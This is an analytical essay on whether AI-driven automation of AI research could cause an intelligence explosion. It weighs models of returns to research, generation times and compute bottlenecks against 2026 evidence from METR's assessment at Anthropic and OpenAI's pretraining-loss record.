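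Twelve orders of magnitude is about forty doublings. If the first took 4.5 months, all forty would take fifteen years in the simple model with r = 1, but less than three and a half years with r = 1.2. In the faster case, the fortieth doubling would take about a day and a half. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective computing, which combines chips and software, could double every day or so as a theoretical maximum. But the simple model leaves out the time needed to train a new AI model, which is currently about three months.

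### Why the length of each round matters

An AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can do any research. The usual models of an intelligence explosion leave out this delay because they are differential equations, in which every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. The philosopher Toby Ord includes the delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

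He calls the time one pass through the loop takes the generation time. A fixed generation time rules out a singularity, as with geohot's three-month chips, but the gains can still be enormous. Suppose each round adds the square of the current ability. An AI that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes three million in the fourth round. The same rule would produce a singularity in a differential equation, but with rounds of fixed length it only produces growth faster than any exponential.

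A singularity requires the time per round of improvement to shrink quickly towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985, when computing speed was doubling about every two years. If AI did the research behind that doubling, each generation of chips would make the AI researchers twice as fast and halve the wait for the next generation, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

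If successive rounds of self-improvement take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each round achieves. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite. Ability then becomes infinite within that time, even if the gains shrink from round to round, as long as they add up without limit. Ord concludes that a singularity depends far more on shortening the rounds than on raising the gain from each one.

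He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and he is not sure that anybody in the field expects ability to actually become infinite. An intelligence explosion could still happen without a singularity. The gain per generation could keep growing while generations stayed the same length, as in the squaring example, or generations could get shorter for a while and then stop shrinking.

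Ord finds the latter course quite plausible, assuming that each round multiplies ability by about the same factor. At first, human research drives steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it levels off near some limit of the hardware, the algorithms or the training data. The explosion on this path is a transition between two exponential growth rates, and its danger depends largely on the second rate. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

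The distinction also limits what anyone could learn from early measurements. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard models would suggest a coming singularity, even though growth that continued in that pattern would never become infinite. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about what happens later. He would also look at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

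### Training runs and experiments

The generation time depends on which part of an AI system is improving. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI that rewrites its own scaffolding, to months for better methods of basic training, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technique. The very short loops probably stop producing gains quickly, because an AI that keeps redesigning its scaffolding may find some improvements but doesn't change the model inside.

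For now, training new models is the main delay in the software loop. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more, and they know of no direct evidence on how far such delays would hold back an intelligence explosion. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, three months of software progress makes AI about 1.6 times as efficient. To sustain ten times that pace with three-month rounds, each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as its predecessor. A gain that large may be possible, but it is far more than laboratories now get from one round.

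AI researchers could shorten the rounds instead. A more efficient training method lets a laboratory reach the same ability in less time, although a gain used for speed cannot also be used to make the model more capable. The laboratory could also keep improving an existing model through fine-tuning and better use of tools. Forethought thinks that a laboratory could develop and test some of these improvements within a day, and cites Epoch AI's estimates that selected ones are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computing. It expects these improvements to run out eventually, after which training time would again limit the speed of progress.

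Experiments also take time, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for a test run to finish. Laboratories already use very small, quicker runs to predict how larger ones will turn out, but some methods that work at small scale fail in the largest models. If AI becomes better at extrapolating from small runs, it could shorten this part of the loop without new chips. Otherwise, the loop has to wait for large experiments, which also compete with one another for computing power.

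None of these delays depends on robots or automated factories. They could make a software explosion slower than in the simplest models, but a loop with three-month rounds can still run four times a year in existing data centres. Outsiders cannot easily tell how long the rounds take inside the leading companies, and Ord suggests that governments require the companies to report it.

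## Whether diminishing returns or scarce computing power would stop it

A software explosion needs no robots, but it needs new ideas and enough computing power to test them. Many sceptics think one or the other would run short. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that AI would then improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

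He gives five reasons. The claim is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical limits end rapid growth, and better hardware and software produce only small gains in intelligence.

Thorstad cites a 1960 forecast to support the demand for strong evidence. The forecast fitted a hyperbolic curve, the kind that becomes infinite in finite time, to past population growth and predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So a curve that fits past growth is poor evidence that the growth will continue through many orders of magnitude.

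A smaller claim needs less evidence, however. Chan and colleagues would call it an intelligence explosion if years of AI progress were squeezed into months, which could happen without any machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, also reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an explosion. Their agreement doesn't prove anything about growth rates, but it makes it harder to assume from the start that the idea is wildly improbable.

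### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, and only huge increases in labour and capital sustained the pace. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would fare no better in the long run, because discoveries would become harder to make for them too.

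Most models of an intelligence explosion already allow for diminishing returns. The returns to research, r, measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, and growth still accelerates if r is above 1. Thorstad cites the chip industry as a prime case of declining productivity. But doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only a little over four doublings. If the effort grew steadily, r was about five, far above the threshold.

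In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam challenged believers in an intelligence explosion with the example of Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran better design software, yet each doubling in chip performance kept taking about the same time. This was probably because people still did most of the thinking, and a better chip did not add any people. If every doubling in chip performance had also doubled the number of chip researchers, returns of five would have been more than enough for an explosion. Intel's history is therefore good evidence about loops that depend on human researchers, but weak evidence about a loop that doesn't.

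The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look for diminishing returns in AI itself in their November 2026 essay, *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

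How much less likely depends on how fast the price is rising. In the simple model of a software explosion, progress becomes more expensive whatever the value of r:

| Returns to research (r) | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Speed of progress once AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | Slows down |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Holds steady |
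| 2 | 1.4 times as much | Speeds up |

Each advance doubles the automated workforce, so progress slows only if the research needed for the next advance more than doubles. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if each advance takes more research than the last.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort. If laboratories bid up one another's salaries, each advance costs more even when ideas are no harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates growth in research effort by subtracting the rise in the price of researchers and computing from the growth in spending.

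Thorstad has a better argument against relying on estimates of r at all. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person but produced a computer where the average person would have produced nothing. Thorstad replies that this example comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Estimates based on a decade or so of AI research have the same problem to a lesser degree, so they are weak evidence about whether the thirtieth doubling will be as easy to achieve as the third. An explosion could therefore start with r above 1 and fizzle out later.

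### The argument from computational complexity

Naam's 2014 essay also contains a mathematical argument against a sudden takeoff. Chemists have worked on simulating molecules since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. Simulation is still hard because the computing power it requires grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest approximate methods scale as N², so a molecule twice as large takes four times as much computing.

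If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, Naam calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41. That successor has a smaller lead over its own designer, so it could improve on itself by only 19%, since the square root of 1.41 is about 1.19. The gains keep shrinking, and together they would only double the first AI's intelligence.

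The levelling-off occurs because the calculation counts only each AI's lead over its predecessor, so the second AI achieves less than the first despite being more intelligent. If an AI's research output depends instead on how intelligent it is, an N² problem corresponds to r = 0.5, and progress slows without ever stopping. Naam would still be right that there is no takeoff, which he wrote requires intelligence to scale linearly or very nearly so. The linear case is r = 1. Most of the published estimates for AI lie close to that value, and the molecular example can't show whether AI research is above or below it.

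The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theory describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, but not how much is needed to begin with. A better method can therefore cut the computation by a factor of hundreds without changing how the problem scales. An AI can also use more hardware than a human brain has. And a small advantage can bring a large reward, as in a chess match or a market where the best product takes most of the sales. Gwern adds that people built a technological civilisation under the same mathematical limits.

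Researchers can also get around a hard problem by solving a slightly different one. Naam used protein folding as an example of a hard problem in 2014. Six years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with near-experimental accuracy by learning from known structures, without simulating the motion of every atom. Gwern's reply shows that complexity alone doesn't make an explosion impossible, but it doesn't establish that AI research has returns above 1.

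### Weak returns to better hardware

Thorstad begins his argument about weak returns with a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in the computing power used had brought roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

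Whether a gain looks linear depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially and says nobody has done so yet. METR's time horizon, which has doubled every few months since 2023, is now a candidate.

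This doesn't refute Thorstad, because the computing power behind the models also grew exponentially. But it moves the argument from how intelligent a computer is, which nobody knows how to measure, to how much research it does with a given amount of computing power.

Physical limits are a weaker objection to a software explosion than to the continuation of Moore's law. Thorstad observes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that tightly packed circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These problems make better chips harder to produce, but a software explosion would run on existing chips. Software also has limits, and an explosion would be short if they are close. If they are many doublings away, most of the consequences would come before software reached those limits.

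### How strong the loop is now

Instead of arguing about returns in general, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop. They ask when it would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people and chips stays the same. The strength of the loop is a product of three numbers:

strength = (returns to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of more efficient software on AI ability)

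The last two numbers are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of all three numbers is above 1, so one low number can stop it even when the others are high. For example, with returns to research of 2, an effect on research effort of 0.3 and an effect on ability of 1, the product is 0.6 and the acceleration fades.

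They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop would be strong enough only if a one-point rise in the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since coding agents appeared, about three-fifths of what is needed. They also see ample evidence that the loop has been getting stronger.

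Naam (2026) uses their model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and gets a much larger shortfall, calculating that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this update of his older case, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he does not think that handing all the research to AI would remove the diminishing returns.

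Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI, where each researcher used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship were constant, doubling the tokens would add only about 7% to the number of experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led him to expect. He also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress, which suggests that some of the help from AI offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

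The token figure may mostly measure a shortage of computing power rather than weak AI. A laboratory can run only as many experiments as its chips allow, however many tokens its AI systems produce while planning them. The figure also would not show whether AI helped OpenAI's researchers choose better experiments. Scarce computing power and weak AI are different objections and need different evidence.

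Neither calibration is firm enough to show how far away a self-sustaining loop is. Two of the economists behind the model call their calibration very loose in a note for METR (2026), and Naam writes that he could well become the next forecaster to underestimate AI. Both figures are also for a loop in which people still do much of the research. The effect of better AI on research effort could grow quickly as AI takes over more of the work, or it could shrink if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate.

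### A million agents

AI systems are easy to copy, so a laboratory could try to make up for the weakness of each AI researcher by running enormous numbers of them. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly help finish a job sooner, and that adding more soon stops helping them solve harder problems. He found that the gains measured in experiments on groups of agents were far smaller than those assumed in studies that predict an explosion. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

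*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that returns diminish because the more computing power and agents a laboratory applies to a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated. The essay also draws on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

These arguments expose a weakness in the simple model of a software explosion, in which every gain in efficiency becomes more researchers of the same quality. If extra copies add little, most of that gain is wasted, but a laboratory could instead use it to train a more capable model. Naam's curves describe groups of agents built on one fixed model, while a self-improvement loop replaces the model in every round. He also extrapolates to a billion agents, far more than anyone has tested together on research.

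There is also some evidence that large groups of agents help. Smith's introduction to Naam's essay mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents. It doesn't show how much the swarm added to what a few copies of the same model could have done, but it is a reason not to assume that groups of agents are effective only on easy problems.

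### One slow step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days of the work a hundredfold but cannot speed up the other ten. The 90 days shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the overall speed-up could never exceed tenfold.

Thorstad uses this arithmetic, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process of self-improvement. He thinks it implausible that every bottleneck would disappear at once. But progress could keep accelerating without that. If AI learned to do half of the ten days of work it couldn't speed up before, at the same hundredfold speed, the project would take about six days and the overall speed-up would rise from ninefold to seventeenfold.

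Researchers who no longer have to do the automated nine-tenths of the work can also help with the rest. If ten times as many people finish that part in one day instead of ten, the project takes 1.9 days and goes about 53 times faster. This works for tasks such as checking results or deciding what to try next, as long as people can divide them up. It doesn't work if those ten days are spent waiting for a computer to finish an experiment.

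Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of the bottleneck within the software. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. Some components are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. They think AI is very likely to help more with some parts of training than others. They expect larger gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, than in designing new architectures, where checking takes many.

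The result would be a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the neglected parts start to limit progress. This is a more modest objection than Thorstad's. A ninefold speed-up that lasted two years would still bring eighteen years of progress at the old rate. Whether a bottleneck makes an explosion harmless therefore depends on when it takes hold.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

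Experiments are the step in AI research that AI is most likely to be unable to speed up. Laboratories test new methods by training models with them, which takes a great deal of computing power. If the number of automated researchers grows but the number of chips does not, each researcher gets less computing power.

More researchers might compensate for scarce computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, discarding bad ideas earlier, or getting the same information from smaller tests. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, and a shortage of chips slows progress without capping it. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage limits total research effort no matter how many researchers are added.

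The difference is large. The following figures come from the standard formula, assuming that researchers and computing power have equal weight and that the number of researchers grows a hundredfold on the same chips:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the effective effort.

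In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If computing and researchers are substitutes, the laboratories should have used much more computing per employee as a result. They compared each company's ratio of computing to staff with the ratio of wages to computing prices, allowing for lasting differences between the companies.

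Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a laboratory uses about six times as much computing per employee if wages double relative to the price of computing. Researchers would then be good substitutes for computing power, and a software explosion would be plausible as long as ideas did not become harder to find too quickly.

They then changed the basic model's assumption that all computing power is equally useful for research, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Their alternative model measures computing power by the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate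 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

If σ were below 1, an explosion could happen only if each advance made further proportional advances easier to find. A fixed team of human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The same 27 yearly observations therefore make an explosion look either plausible or very unlikely, depending on what counts as an experiment.

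The data are not good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every laboratory always used one-third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A wrong ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time. Both results could then be wrong, and the pessimistic one could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

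In the pessimistic model, a more efficient training method improves the experiments and the best models together, so a laboratory that keeps testing at the scale of its best models can run no more tests than before. Learning more from small tests would raise that limit. If AI systems could predict a large model's behaviour from an experiment a thousandth of its size, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips.

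Later work has not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so the explosions in his simulations occur without that constraint.

METR's note reviews possible shortages of data, training computing, inference computing (used to run finished models) and experiments. It finds no overwhelming evidence that any of these would stop an acceleration, and concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid one. That is a reason for caution, but a lack of proof that shortages will limit progress doesn't show that progress will continue unhindered. Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them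 to.

### Who would pay for more computing

The models hold the number of chips fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory that runs short of computing power for experiments can therefore try to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce still more capable AI. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires manufacturing chips.

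Better software doesn't necessarily bring in more money for computing power. The economist John Quiggin points out that spending on computing depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Suppose better software halves the price of a piece of AI work. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy about 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more, so the industry has more money for chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. More efficient AI would then shrink the budget for the computing power that further research needs, unless the AI also became good enough to sell for new kinds of work.

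## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

Most of the data behind the estimates of r and σ come from years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research that a feedback loop, if one exists, could start to show inside the companies. That autumn, Anthropic let outside evaluators look for one, and OpenAI published a previously private record of its training progress.

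### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the nonprofit evaluator METR released on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team also saw staff surveys and the scores of unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

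METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

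That interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR had Anthropic's computing figures and, as Lorica reports, was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration in the company's models. If that growth had sped up sharply in late 2025, the models might have improved faster with no help from AI. METR's conclusion counts against the growth reading of the practical singularity argument, which holds that self-improvement has to wait for changes in the physical world. But it doesn't test for a software explosion, which would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, because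 AI companies were still adding chips quickly.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2, so Anthropic would be progressing about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without the extra help from AI. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

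Outsiders can't repeat most of this analysis because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developments". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

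Anthropic was more definite in public than in private. Its public risk report in August said that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. The private version also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The errors were too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the wording affected how alarming the result sounded. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

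### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

Some of the acceleration may come from a change in training methods that AI did not cause. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in 2024. Laboratories train them heavily with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The best fit for the three measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep accelerating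 did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't establish whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. The fourth measure, which allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applies this to METR's result. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly steady before and after its speed-up. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be explained by the same change in training, made a year later.

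This is a good objection to attributing the whole 1.9 to AI, and METR partly concedes it in its remark about late 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests splitting the curve differently, with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump with a milder change of slope also fits its graph quite well. That would leave less of the acceleration for AI assistance to explain.

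### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

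Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most progress in AI comes from better prediction, and that other methods mostly use the intelligence that prediction creates. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of about 37%, and the last model about 47%.

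OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen at about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

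Standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown. They relate the loss to C, the effective computing used in training, which grows with more chips or with better methods:

loss = E + A / C^α

A and α are positive constants, and E is a floor set by the part of the text that no model could predict. If computing (C) grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each time. For example, a gap of 0.40 that shrinks by a tenth each year falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third.

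For the loss to fall seven times as fast under this law, C would have to double at least seven times as often. If C had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year. If it had been growing by 50% a year, it would now have to grow 17-fold a year.

The second case looks closer to what happened, because OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. The loss began to drop again with GPT-5.3.

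gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, takes this as a sign that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had worked out in the ordinary way, and then trained a few larger models on computing power it already had. The timing fits the bend in METR's graph. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that it is the hypothesis to beat.

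The backlog explanation is a strong one. OpenAI could release a backlog only once, so if the explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow down as the old ideas run out. But AI may still have helped by speeding up the repairs or finding some of the methods. One METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently. The loss record alone can't show whether people or AI found the efficiencies.

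The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more exceptional than it was.

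Even an accurate loss record would leave out a large part of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from RL. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, at fixed perplexity, freely downloadable models improve 52% as fast as the best freely downloadable models do, with a range of 35% to 75%. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, also warns that loss does not depend on RL.

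Loss also seems able to fall faster than ability rises. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell faster than its earlier trend, but two capability indices, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not mean a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

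### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Neither record shows how much of the research AI does. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system could yet design and develop its own successor unaided. The company has also published a chart of its work by level of automation. The highest level, Level 5, seems to mean that AI does a task fully autonomously, and it made up 0% of the work in September 2026.

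In the OpenAI figures that Naam cites, token use grew far more than the number of experiments, which shows that AI activity can grow much faster than research.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much faster research goes when AI writes most of the code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If a researcher used to spend half the working day on code and AI doesn't help with the other half, output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other than the model assumes.

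The estimate changes more if the new code is worth less than the old. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. If it writes 1.8 times as many, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the researcher's output only about doubles. Researchers also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching an experiment run. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable estimate, but others at METR dispute its assumptions.

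Research progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up a laboratory's research by less than 2.8 times. Kwa borrows a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. This is close to the 1.6 implied by METR's later guess about Anthropic, although Kwa started from lines of code and METR from benchmark scores. Both estimates have wide enough margins of error that the match could be luck.

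Researchers' own estimates are higher. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI had raised output fourfold. METR (2026) had low confidence in an earlier survey of this kind because it had few participants and coarse, poorly framed questions. People also misjudge their own speed. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had little experience with AI and used much weaker models, so the trial casts more doubt on surveys than on a speed-up in 2026.

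### Narayanan's chain

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, responded to Anthropic's chart by listing things that people confuse: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Having one of them doesn't guarantee the next.

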